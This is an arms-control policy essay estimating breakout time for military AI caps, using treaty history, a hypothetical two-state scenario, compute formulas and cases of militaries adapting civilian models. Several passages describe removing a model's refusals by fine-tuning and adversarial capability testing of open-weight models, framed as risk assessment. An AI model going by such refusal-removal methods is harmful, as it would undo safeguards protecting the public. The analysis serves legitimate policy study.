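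The preparation still saved time. Japan took two years and eight months to build the carrier Taihō, from July 1941 to March 1944 (MacDonald, 1963, *The End of the 'Bokubokan' in WW II*). The comparison overstates the saving, since Taihō was far larger and heavily armoured. MacDonald calls the results of Japan's quick conversions "discouraging". American aircraft sank Shōhō in her first battle, in the Coral Sea on 7 May 1942. The structure of a third converted tender, Ryūhō, was so weak that the yard had to strengthen it. But when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Zuihō was one of only nine carriers on MacDonald's list, and she fought until October 1944.

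Neither conversion broke Japan's carrier quota, because the treaties had lapsed before either began. Japan had built the hulls while the treaties were in force, keeping the option to convert them later. Together, the two finished carriers displaced about 22,500 tons, more than a quarter of the tonnage that the quota had allowed. A domain cap with an expiry date would have the same weakness if it limited only deployed systems. Maren could prepare while the treaty was in force and field its swarms within weeks of its expiry.

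Japan's liners give some evidence that Article XIV worked where it applied. History of War's *Taiyo Class aircraft carriers* describes three passenger liners of the Nitta Maru class, which were funded in 1937, the first year without the treaty, and designed for easy conversion into carriers. Two of them entered service as liners before the navy requisitioned them and converted them into the carriers Unyō, completed in May 1942, and Chūyō, completed that November. In these examples, Japan prepared naval ships for conversion while Article XIV was in force and merchant ships after the treaty ended, as one would expect if the article restrained only the ships it covered. These are too few ships to show that the article caused the difference, especially as Japan went to war with China in 1937 and had other reasons to want more carriers.

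### Why the ABM Treaty limited radars

An anti-ballistic missile system tracks incoming warheads with radars and destroys them with interceptor missiles. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union each relied on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A defence covering one side's whole territory would have weakened the other's threat of retaliation and encouraged it to build more missiles. Article I of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1972, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) barred each side from deploying such a defence or providing "a base" for one. The treaty therefore restricted the capacity to build a territorial defence as well as the defence itself.

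The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend two areas each, with at most a hundred launchers and a hundred interceptors per area. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area each. The limits covered components under construction, in repair or in storage, as well as those in use. The treaty also banned launchers that could reload rapidly, since a hundred of them could have done the work of several hundred ordinary launchers.

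A state planning a breakout could have made interceptors in factories and stored them, but it would have had far more trouble with large phased-array radars, which took years to build. Such a radar has a fixed face covered with many small antennas and steers its beam electronically, so it can follow many objects at once. A nationwide defence would need several of them to direct the interceptors. The Soviet Union built one early-warning radar of this kind at Gabala in Azerbaijan between 1977 and 1985. It started the Don-2N, its missile-defence radar outside Moscow, in 1978 and commissioned it in 1989.

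If a state can build all the parts of a system at the same time, its breakout time is the time needed for the slowest part:

T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ), where each t is the time needed for one part.

If a state building all three components at once needed two years for interceptors, three for launchers and eight for radars, its breakout time would be eight years. A treaty that doubled the time for interceptors to four years would not lengthen this, because the state would still be waiting for the radars. If the state already had the radars, its breakout time would fall to three years. A treaty should therefore limit radars, as long as they remain the slowest component to build.

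The treaty could not ban large radars outright, because both sides also needed them to warn of an attack. Instead, Article VI required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. The commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of* explains that radars placed this way would not contribute to an effective defence of points in the interior. A radar on the coast can detect approaching missiles, but it cannot follow them to their targets once they have passed overhead.

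An agreed statement attached to the ABM Treaty limited other large phased-array radars according to their "potential", the average power they emit in watts multiplied by the antenna's area in square metres. A radar with a potential above three million had to fit one of the treaty's permitted categories, or be used to track objects in space or verify compliance. The treaty also limited conversion, because negotiators worried that a state might upgrade its anti-aircraft missiles and their radars until they could stop ballistic missiles. Article VI forbade giving them that ability or testing them "in an ABM mode". The other side had some chance of observing such tests.

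### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American satellites spotted a large phased-array radar under construction near Yeniseysk, in the Krasnoyarsk region of Siberia. It was a Daryal radar, like the one at Gabala. According to Britannica's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, it was 800 km from the nearest border. The United States claimed in 1984 that it violated the location rule.

Moscow replied that the station would track satellites, a use the agreed statement allowed at any location. Washington thought it was an early-warning radar, and its design supported that view. Satellite photographs could show where the radar stood and which way it faced, but not what its operators would use it for. Because of the exception for space tracking, compliance depended on the radar's purpose, a question the location rule alone would have avoided.

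The argument lasted until 1989, when the Soviet government admitted that the radar's location violated the treaty and agreed to dismantle the radar, which had never operated. The admission did not establish that Moscow had been preparing a national defence, which would have required far more than one radar.

The complaint took five years to settle, but the United States lost little by waiting because the radar was so slow to build. If the system had taken eight weeks to finish, the Soviet Union could have used it long before the diplomats agreed on what it was. The long construction time also gave value to the treaty's exit clause. Either side could withdraw on six months' notice, as the United States did in 2002, but a state without the radars would still have needed years to build a national defence after leaving.

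### Limiting preparation or the slowest component

A rule against preparing for conversion has to identify suspicious features in an object that is itself legal. The London Treaty did this with numerical limits, so nobody had to prove what a naval architect intended, and the tenders' guns and seaplanes exactly matched those limits. Such a rule also covers only the kinds of object its drafters thought of. Article XIV barred these preparations in merchant ships, but Japan could still use naval ones.

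Limiting the slowest component avoids many of these problems, because a state can prepare everything else and still have to wait. But the limit then depends on that component staying slow to build. If engineers had learned to build the radars in a year, or to do the same job with mobile ones, the location rule would have gained much less time. The ABM Treaty banned mobile land-based components and provided for a review every five years. The Washington Treaty likewise called for a conference after eight years to consider "possible technical and scientific developments". The Iran deal used both approaches, sealing spare centrifuges in storage while capping the enriched uranium stockpile and the number of centrifuges in use.

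Both the naval treaties and the ABM Treaty relied on the objects they limited being too large to hide. The tenders' hulls were about 200 metres long, and the Krasnoyarsk receiver building was about 100 metres high. The naval treaties had no inspectors, so they depended on what governments declared and what foreigners could see in ports and shipyards. The ABM Treaty depended on each side's own observation, chiefly by satellite. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's observation or deliberately conceal things from it.

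Even a large ship could be hard to assess from outside. Ten months after American aircraft bombed Zuihō, a recognition sheet from the US Division of Naval Intelligence (1943) correctly listed her as the former tender Takasaki, converted in 1940, and gave roughly the right length. But it put her displacement at 15,000 tons and her speed at 25 knots, both with question marks, when the true figures were about 11,300 tons and 28 knots.

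Toska could watch Maren's drone factories and training grounds much as the Americans watched Krasnoyarsk, but it could not photograph a recognition model. From outside, twelve days of fine-tuning on a single chip would look like any other work in a data centre.

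## How would breakout time be calculated for a narrow military AI system?

Iran's breakout time could be calculated with a single division because it covered only enrichment. No single step dominates in that way for narrow military AI. Fine-tuning a model may take an afternoon, while arming drones and training crews to use them may take a year. An estimate still needs a starting point and an endpoint, but it also needs the steps in between, how long each takes, and which must wait for others.

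### Choosing the finish line

Maren and Toska ban swarms of more than twenty drones, but a swarm can exceed that limit without working. If launching thirty drones together counts as a breakout even when they all miss, Maren can break out in ten days. A more useful definition of breakout combines a level of performance on an agreed test with a number of units held by the armed forces. The two governments might choose a swarm that hits eight out of ten vehicles on an unfamiliar range while its radios are being jammed, and then set the threshold at one such swarm or at fifty.

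The governments would have to agree on terrain, weather and how many attempts a system gets, because the test conditions matter as much as the score. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested an open-weight model from their employer, OpenAI, on hacking puzzles from professional competitions and estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Someone searching published code for flaws can make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably can't. Both sides would also have to keep the test secret until the day, since a state could otherwise fine-tune a model on the answers. Secrecy would not stop a state from submitting a deliberately weak version to look harmless.

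Even with an exact test, breakout time depends on what the two sides count as success. Gan models a pause in frontier AI between a leader and a follower six months behind. A follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader's frozen level after twelve months, so its breakout time is a year if success means overtaking the leader. But if success means being first to the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, the same cheating never succeeds, even if the leader waits out the whole 36-month pause before restarting. Gan counts being overtaken as the loss, assuming that even a temporary lead has value because a state can use it before either side reaches the final milestone. The same assumption is reasonable for drone swarms if Toska fears a surprise attack. If it fears a long war, in which it would have time to build swarms of its own, a threshold of one swarm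 is too strict.

### The starting stock

The starting stock is the models, chips, data, and staff that the treaty allows a state to keep, plus any permitted platforms that would carry or run the system, such as drones or army computer networks.

Every state's stock should include open-weight models. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them, so the draft agreement would limit only further training of these models, to 10^23 FLOP. It would also let anyone keep up to sixteen H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. That many H100 chips fit in two servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a treaty on these terms would leave every state with at least that much computing in its stock.

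Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving existing chips in place might make breakout time too short for others to intervene. If states instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, they think a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still chose to keep the chips and rely on monitoring, because people would otherwise lose the use of existing AI. Their concern is superintelligence, which they expect to need large amounts of computing. A state that had chips but no data centre to house them would have to build one before a large training run, though it could fine-tune a recognition model without one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at about four months, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre at twelve.

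Data are harder to count than chips. Maren's army may hold years of legal surveillance footage in which analysts have already marked every lorry and tank, and an inspector who doesn't know about the archive will include weeks of labelling in the breakout estimate that Maren can skip. Staff are also hard to count, since the engineers who write formation software for drone light shows could write it for military swarms.

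### The computing step

The computing step is the one part of the estimate with a simple formula:

t = W / (n × s × u).

W is the number of operations the training needs, n is the number of chips, s is the rated speed of each chip in operations per second, and u is utilisation, the fraction of that speed the chips achieve. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 10^15, so at 40% utilisation it delivers about 4 × 10^14.

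Engineers often estimate W for a language model as six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word). Computing the output takes about two of these, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

As an illustration, take a base model with 13 billion parameters and 100,000 military records of 500 tokens each, roughly the dimensions of ChatBIT, a Chinese military chatbot. The records contain 5 × 10^7 tokens, so one pass through them takes

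6 × 1.3 × 10^10 × 5 × 10^7 = 3.9 × 10^18 operations.

One chip delivering 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish one pass of 3.9 × 10^18 operations in 9,750 seconds, or under three hours. Three passes would take about eight hours. A run of 10^24 operations would take a thousand such chips 29 days, or a single chip 79 years.

The result depends heavily on the assumed chip speed. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which their draft requires reporting and approval, in 7.3 days. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, it would take 18 days. The shorter time assumes that the chips work on 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and that they reach half their rated speed. Both assumptions are defensible, but the longer estimate is about two and a half times the shorter one. Iranian and American estimates of the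 IR-1 centrifuge's output differed by less than that. A treaty that used the formula would have to specify the number format and the utilisation in advance.

Most of the computing for the example model was done before anyone considered a military use. Suppose its developer first trained it on a trillion tokens, a plausible amount for its size. That would take 7.8 × 10^22 operations, 20,000 times as many as one pass through the military records. The base model would then have already received 99.995% of the computing needed for the military version, while uranium enriched to 20% has received about nine-tenths of the separative work needed to reach weapons grade.

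The comparison with uranium enrichment holds for the amount of work but not for the certainty of the result. An operator who keeps feeding 20% uranium through suitable centrifuges will get 90% uranium and can predict how long it will take. Engineers who keep fine-tuning a model may find that its score stops rising well below the required level. They may also need much more than one pass. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing and trained their model mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. A single pass is therefore the low end of a wide range for W.

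### From the steps to a total

Steps can overlap, so adding up their durations overestimates breakout time. For example, Maren's armourers can fit out drones while its engineers are still labelling pictures. The table gives invented durations for three finish lines. One is a tool, in use at twenty headquarters, that picks out military units and places from intercepted messages. A second cap might forbid this tool. The other two finish lines are one working swarm of thirty drones and fifty such swarms with trained crews.

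| Step (days, all invented) | Text tool | One swarm | Fifty swarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling data | 28 | 21 | 21 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Integration with networks or drones | 21 | 14 | 14 |
| Testing | 10 | 14 | 126 |
| Production | 1 | 28 | 84 |
| Troop training | 14 | 28 | 112 |
| Sum of all steps | 75 | 112 | 364 |
| Breakout time | 40 | 56 | 364 |

To find the breakout time, work out the earliest day on which each step can finish. That is the step's own duration plus the finishing day of the latest step it has to wait for:

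E(i) = d(i) + max E(j), taken over every step j that must finish before step i can start.

A step with no prerequisites finishes after its own duration. Breakout time is the day the last step finishes, which equals the total duration of the longest chain of dependent steps.

For the text tool, engineers must prepare the data, fine-tune the model, test it and copy it to the headquarters, in that order, which takes 28 + 1 + 10 + 1 = 40 days. Meanwhile, technicians connect the unadapted base model to the army's networks, and analysts then practise on it. With the final copying, this takes 21 + 14 + 1 = 36 days. Breakout time is the longer of the two, 40 days, of which the data take 28. If Maren already has a labelled archive, it skips those 28 days, but breakout time falls only to 36 days because Maren must still connect the model to the networks and give the analysts time to practise.

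For one swarm, the engineers need 42 days to prepare the data, fine-tune the recognition model and install it on the drones. During that time, Maren can also arm thirty drones, which takes 28 days, and train the crew on the remotely piloted drones that the treaty permits, which takes another 28 days but can be done in parallel. Flight trials then take two weeks, bringing the total to the eight weeks in the original example. In the one week of fine-tuning, sixteen chips can complete about four runs of 10^21 FLOP, which together stay below the reporting threshold that Scher and colleagues propose. Cutting computing power tenfold would extend fine-tuning to ten weeks and more than double the breakout time, but it would leave Maren with fewer than two chips.

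Maren's army would take a year to field fifty swarms if it were careful and did everything in order. The airframes take little of that time, since 1,500 drones are about half a day's output for Maren's factories, and fine-tuning takes 2% of it. Most of the year goes on trials against jamming and in different weather, fitting the drones with weapons and better radios, and training units. A less careful army would start fitting out the drones as soon as the software was on board, without waiting for the trials. This would cut the total to 280 days, but the army might have to refit the whole fleet if the trials went badly.

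The same method gives two years for Toska, which starts with a different stock. Suppose Toska needs 90 weeks to obtain aircraft and explosive charges under an embargo, and another 14 for trials and crew training. Its engineers could start the software 84 weeks in and still finish on time, so losing all its chips for the first year would not delay its first swarm.

Project managers call the longest chain of dependent tasks the critical path, and have used it to plan large projects since the late 1950s. *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) applied the method to a state trying to build a first small batch of weapons in secret, with about 200 tasks and 600 dependencies between them. With limited resources, the project took 338 weeks. Doubling every resource, including money, cut this only to 260 weeks, because each task has a minimum duration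 that extra resources can't reduce. A state that already had the enriched uranium still needed 208 weeks. Former US officials estimated that Iran would need about a year for the steps after enrichment, a quarter as long. Part of the gap is probably because Iran had been preparing for decades, while the state in the model began with little more than ore and a budget.

Suppose Maren likewise already had its key ingredient, a tested recognition model, on the day it decided to break out. A cap that covered only deployed systems would allow this. Maren would still have to arm the drones and hold the flight trials, but its first swarm would be ready in 42 days instead of 56.

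The method also makes an estimate easier to correct, because an error matters only if it changes the length of the longest chain. The longest single step may not be on that chain. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown et al., 2009) gives a small example in which the critical path consists of five four-week tasks with a week between each, and a separate twelve-week task has two weeks to spare. Misjudging the twelve-week task by two weeks would not change the total, but if it ran six weeks late, it would delay the whole project by four. Analysts estimating Maren's breakout time would therefore have to check the steps on chains that are nearly as long, as well as those on the longest one.

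### Estimating latent capability by trial

Toska's analysts could estimate how long it takes to arm thirty drones from factory records or by arming thirty themselves. The software steps are harder to estimate, because nobody can tell by inspecting a base model how good it will be after fine-tuning. The practical method is to give a skilled team a permitted model, the data and chips that a violator would have, and a fixed budget, then measure how close the team gets to the target capability and how long that takes.

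AI developers already do the performance part of this calculation. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned it to see how capable a determined adversary could make it in biology and hacking. Its biology scores rose, partly because it no longer refused requests, but on average they remained below those of o3, an earlier model that OpenAI kept on its own servers. The hacking results hardly changed. The gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and on simulated computer networks the model solved nothing unless the researchers gave it hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the adapted model did not reach "High", the level at which OpenAI considers a model to add significantly to existing risks of severe harm.

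The hacking result shows why the computing formula cannot give a breakout time by itself. Wallace and colleagues trace most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. Specialised training did little to fix these, since the model had already been through extensive general training. If a treaty had set its finish line at "High" in hacking, a state with only this model would have had no finite breakout time by this route, however many chips it owned. A stronger open-weight model would change that immediately, and Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued at a similar pace. An estimate by trial is valid only for the base model tested, so analysts would have to repeat it whenever someone published a better one.

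A trial gives a lower bound on capability. Success shows that the model can reach the target, but failure may only mean that the team used the wrong methods. Wallace and colleagues list several possible shortcomings in their own trial. Their training data were small and patchy, with many cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools and did not try further general training on the material that OpenAI had filtered out. They also compared it with rival open-weight models that they had not adapted, so they probably underestimated what those models could be made to do. A state seeking the shortest route would start from whichever model responded best, so a trial on one model gives little information about the whole stock.

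If a trial underestimates a system's capability, analysts will overestimate breakout time, and Toska might believe it had a year when it had a month. The Iranian figure was too short, which is the safer error. Analysts could compensate by subtracting a margin from the estimate or by setting the trial's pass mark below the capability that counts as breakout, but they couldn't determine the size of either adjustment from the trial itself.

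A trial by experts can also underestimate a particular state's breakout time, which depends on the state's own expertise as well as on the model. OpenAI's researchers used what the company calls its "field-leading training stack", and Toska, with few AI engineers, would probably do worse with the same model.

Unlike nuclear inspections, trials with open-weight models need no access to the other side. Toska can download any model that Maren can and test it at home, or ask a more capable ally to do so. It learns nothing this way about Maren's private models, unpublished data or the skill of its engineers. Any team that succeeds will also have built the forbidden system, or at least its software. OpenAI did not release the weights of its adapted models, and governments running joint trials would have to agree on who keeps the results and who destroys them.

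### One bomb, one file

The objection that nobody would break out for a single bomb doesn't apply to software, because once one copy of the 13-billion-parameter model passes the test, Maren can make as many as it wants. It can also run the model on a thousand old messages to find its mistakes without using anything up. Running the copies requires chips, but not many, because reading a record takes only the two operations per parameter that produce an output, a third of the work of training on it. At the same speed, the chip that fine-tuned the model in three hours could read all 100,000 records in under an hour.

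For a text tool, the number of units required for breakout has little effect on breakout time. Ten times as many headquarters would need more cables and more trained analysts, but a thousand analysts could use the same model that one analyst can use on the fortieth day. If the cap exists because of what the tool can do, Toska should treat its response window as ending when the first copy passes the test.

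The old objection still applies to drone swarms. The other forty-nine swarms need no further software work, but each drone still needs a charge, a radio and a place in a trained unit. In the careful schedule, 308 of the 364 days come after the first swarm has passed its trials. If Maren uses its only thirty drones in a demonstration or a first attack, it has to arm another thirty, though it still has the file that guided them.

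## How fast has civilian AI been turned to military use?

The step times in Maren's plan are invented, and armed forces rarely publish real ones, but past cases of militaries adopting civilian AI give some elapsed times. The start and end events differ from case to case. Most of these times start on the day a company released a model, because that date is public, whereas breakout time starts with a government's decision, which is usually secret. Many end with a research paper or a call for bids, well before any soldier could rely on the result.

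### ChatBIT

The best-known case is ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence analysts that six Chinese researchers described in June 2024. Two of them worked at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the rest at two civilian universities. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that existing language models produced made-up facts too often for intelligence work on public sources. The team therefore collected about 100,000 military dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models.

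Later accounts are inconsistent about which Llama the team used, which affects the elapsed time. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that it was "Llama 2 13B", released in February 2023, but Meta released the first Llama that February and Llama 2 in July. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also calls the base model Llama 2, but he cites Meta's February 2023 paper and gives a training corpus of one trillion tokens, which is right for the first Llama and half the figure for the second. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, still names Llama 2.

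ChatBIT was almost certainly built on the first Llama. Zhang and colleagues name "LLaMA-13B" as the base, and they compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of the first Llama. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study of Chinese military intelligence for the security firm Recorded Future, also names Llama 13B.

The article was published sixteen months after the release of the base model, and eleven months after the release of Llama 2. Computing can have taken very little of the sixteen months, since fine-tuning a model of this size on this many records takes hours. The team spent the rest deciding to use the model, collecting the records, testing, writing and waiting for the journal, and only they know how long each step took.

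Cheung describes a technique that makes such adaptation even cheaper, citing the ChatBIT article. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the base model's numbers unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Some of the matrices in a 13-billion-parameter Llama are 5,120 by 5,120, or about 26 million numbers each. For each of these, LoRA can train two matrices of 5,120 by 16 and add their product to the original. Together, the two hold about 164,000 numbers, 0.6% as many as the original. Most of the saving is in memory, so the job fits on fewer and cheaper chips.

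Zhang and colleagues ran modest tests, putting military questions to ChatBIT and Vicuna and scoring the answers with BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and word sequences that an answer shares with a reference answer. ChatBIT was ahead by 1.6 to 3.2 points on four such scores, which usually run from 0 to 100. These scores are a poor check for invented facts, the fault the team set out to cure, because an answer with one invented date shares nearly all its words with the correct one. Cheung reports two more persuasive examples. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT gave an accurate description and Vicuna an incorrect one. Asked about a Chinese measure of how much a weapon adds to combat power, Vicuna gave a superficial answer. But Vicuna had no military fine-tuning, so ChatBIT should have done better.

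Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. The figure comes from Vicuna's developers, who had claimed that their model reached about 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, a weaker system than GPT-4. They used GPT-4 as the judge and called the test unscientific.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, asked what new capability ChatBIT could have gained from 100,000 records, which she called "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Her comparison is only partly fair, because fine-tuning sets are always small by that standard, and Vicuna's developers had used about 70,000 conversations. But she is right that so few records can't teach a model much about war that it didn't already know. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in the Taipei Times, dismissed the base model as a "single, and outdated, version"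 of an American model. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

Other Chinese defence researchers took about as long to reach a similar point. Cheung describes a study by staff of the state aircraft maker AVIC, who used Llama 2 to choose jamming settings in simulated air combat and reported reward scores 25 to 31 percent better. Their article appeared in October 2024, fifteen months after Meta released Llama 2. The aircraft were all simulated, so this work was also far from a fielded system.

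### DeepSeek in the PLA's tenders

The interval looks much shorter if it ends with a purchase request. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model V3 in December 2024 and R1, which reasons step by step before answering, in January 2025. The first PLA or defence-industry procurement document Haver found that names DeepSeek dates from February, a month after R1. By late May there were over 150 references, some of them in the same documents.

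Other counts are smaller. The Taipei Times (2025) reported in October that Reuters had seen a dozen PLA tenders that year indicating use of DeepSeek, and one naming Alibaba's rival model, Qwen. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, also published in October, found dozens of distinct documents over six months on a procurement platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. The PLA was plainly interested, but these are a tiny part of its buying. The month also measures how quickly offices can ask for something, and the contractor's work starts afterwards.

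*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes several of the requests they collected at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and comparing images, and another request was for DeepSeek software to command a cluster of unmanned vehicles. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which US law bars from export to China, to run 70-billion and 32-billion-parameter models for modelling radar and infrared signatures. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would let anyone keep the same number of H100-equivalents without monitoring.

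McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the PLA "is deploying" commercial models, but they concede that public documents cannot support comprehensive claims about its adoption of AI, and that caveat is safer to rely on than their conclusion. CSET's earlier study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), was more cautious. It examined thousands of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024 as evidence of what the PLA wanted.

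Contractors' own accounts come closer to showing delivery. Haver traces the case of TRS, a Chinese data company that sells tools for analysing public sources. TRS launched its own language model in June 2023 and says it rebuilt it on a DeepSeek model in April 2024. In March 2025, less than two months after R1 came out, it announced that it had integrated R1 and used the result to build a model for strategic simulations. It names the PLA's National Defence University among the customers for its intelligence model. If the claims are true, a firm that already has the data connections, user interface and military customers can change the base model in weeks, because its starting stock, in breakout terms, includes most of the work.

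An army without such a supplier has to organise its data first. In late 2024, the research academy of Norinco, a state arms group, applied to patent an intelligence model adapted from ChatGLM, a Chinese open-weight family. According to Haver, the academy would gather material from agents, intercepts, satellite images, captured equipment and public sources, and build nine datasets from it. Military specialists would check, supplement and keep updating the fine-tuning examples. The academy does not say how long each step would take, but fine-tuning is one of the shortest.

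Chinese researchers have also used distillation to learn from models whose weights they can't download. They put many questions to a strong model and train a smaller one on its answers. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military-linked researchers used the technique widely, according to Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026). One PLA intelligence and cyber unit could not send classified work to an outside model, so it had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then used them to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. The team published in 2025, when GPT-3.5 was more than two years old.

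Distillation partly replaces slow hand labelling, and it lets a state that can query a closed model train its own model on the outputs. But the distilled model picks up only some of the larger one's abilities, according to experts quoted in Головне в Україні's *Китайські військові використовували моделі OpenAI та Anthropic для розвитку оборонного ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters review.

PLA specialists have doubts about the AI they are buying. The Jamestown Foundation cites defence institutes that found uneven response times, results that were hard to reproduce on a strained network, and tests on too few samples to be reliable. Instructors at an artillery and air defence academy thought DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles and preferred V3 as more compact, though it sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. In fact, R1 is V3 with further training, and both have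 671 billion parameters. Another paper put DeepSeek's size at an eighth of GPT-4's and concluded that it could run on drones, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. A drone could carry one of the much smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and the Chinese authors may have meant those. Their praise for DeepSeek's battlefield uses is therefore weak evidence that any such use exists.

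### Onto American classified networks

US companies build the leading closed models and will sell them to the government, but the armed forces have to get them onto networks cut off from the internet. Microsoft brought GPT-4 to a top-secret cloud for US intelligence agencies in May 2024, and one of its executives told Bloomberg that the work had taken eighteen months.

Microsoft's project to provide GPT-4 as a classified service took eighteen months, from November 2022 to May 2024. Press accounts can make this sound like the time from public release to classified service, which was less than fourteen months because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Much of the work was on infrastructure, including the overhaul of a supercomputer in Iowa, and would not have to be repeated for the next model. In May 2024 the agencies still had to test and accredit the service.

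The US Department of War (2026), as the government now calls the Defense Department, aims to give troops the latest AI models "within 30 days of public release". In a memorandum of 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department's chief AI office to arrange this with suppliers and made it a primary criterion for buying models. He also set up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. He accepted the risk of "imperfect alignment", which he judged to be smaller than the risk of moving too slowly.

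When the civilian system comes first, the time is measured from public release to military deployment, and the main obstacle is permission. Before software can run on a military network, officials must assess its security and issue an authority to operate. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a US Navy officer's study of how the three services buy AI, finds that this routinely takes three to six months or longer. The Army may need a second assessment before it can move a system from its office network to equipment in the field. The services also don't have to accept each other's test results. For example, if the Air Force had certified a model that predicts engine failures, the Navy would still evaluate it from scratch before using it on ship turbines.

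It is not publicly known whether the department has met the thirty-day target for any model. Courtney, writing in April 2026, reports no case in which it had. He expects the new board to help only with individual obstacles after they arise, because it creates no standing fast route for models. The chief AI office must report deployment speed for the department's main AI projects to the deputy secretary every month, so the figures may exist, but the order does not require anyone to publish them. For now, three to six months is a better estimate than thirty days of how long deployment takes in practice.

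Authorisation time is a poor guide to breakout time because a government can shorten it by order. If Maren's generals decided to break a treaty, they would probably not wait six months for their own security office. An analyst who used peacetime adoption as the measure would then overestimate Maren's breakout time, which is the more dangerous error for Toska. Maren could not waive the data preparation that Courtney identifies. A Navy model trained on sonar recordings is useless to the Army without Army data, and if the two services label their records differently, someone has to convert them before fine-tuning can start. Testers also need data that the supplier has not trained on. A state in a hurry might skip the tests, but the model would still need the converted data.

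### Coding models

A chatbot needs military records to be adapted for military use, but a model that finds faults in software may need nothing added to be used for cyberattack, because finding and repairing faults is ordinary civilian work. A cap on AI for cyberattack would therefore mean forbidding an ability that software companies are paying for, and that a state could gain simply by getting access to the model.

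Developers of closed models can refuse a customer or a request. Anthropic told Reuters that it provides no commercial access to its Claude models in China. But Reuters found that researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, had used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media. Although Haiku was the smallest model of its generation and the researchers were not using it for cyberattack, the case shows that a ban on sales does not keep determined researchers out.

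Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have no such barrier, and users can remove their refusals by fine-tuning, as Wallace and colleagues did. The useful measure here is how long open-weight models take to match a level that the best closed models have reached. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July 2026 that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

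Unlike a breakout time, the lag between closed and open-weight models runs whether or not a state has decided to break out. Suppose Maren and Toska forbid any AI that passes a certain test of finding software flaws, and the best closed model first passes it in January. By the institute's estimate, an open-weight model would pass between May and August. Until then, Toska would have to obtain the closed model or improve a weaker one, and Wallace and colleagues found that fine-tuning hardly raised their model's hacking scores. Toska might do better to wait. Once the open-weight model is released, Toska's breakout time is however long it takes to download the model and set it up, and the same is true of every other state with a few suitable chips.

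Four to seven months is an estimate for particular models on particular tests, and the lag in real operations could be longer. A state also needs people who can judge the model's findings and knowledge of the networks it cares about, and downloading a model provides neither. The lag could also grow if developers stopped publishing their best weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a November report that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. If so, preventing this extraction, known as distillation, would lengthen the lag. Chinese developers reject the claim, and Moonshot, a leading developer, said in July that its Kimi K3 owed its performance to its own innovations. The committee wants tougher measures against China and isn't a neutral judge, but the Reuters review shows that Chinese researchers use the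 technique.

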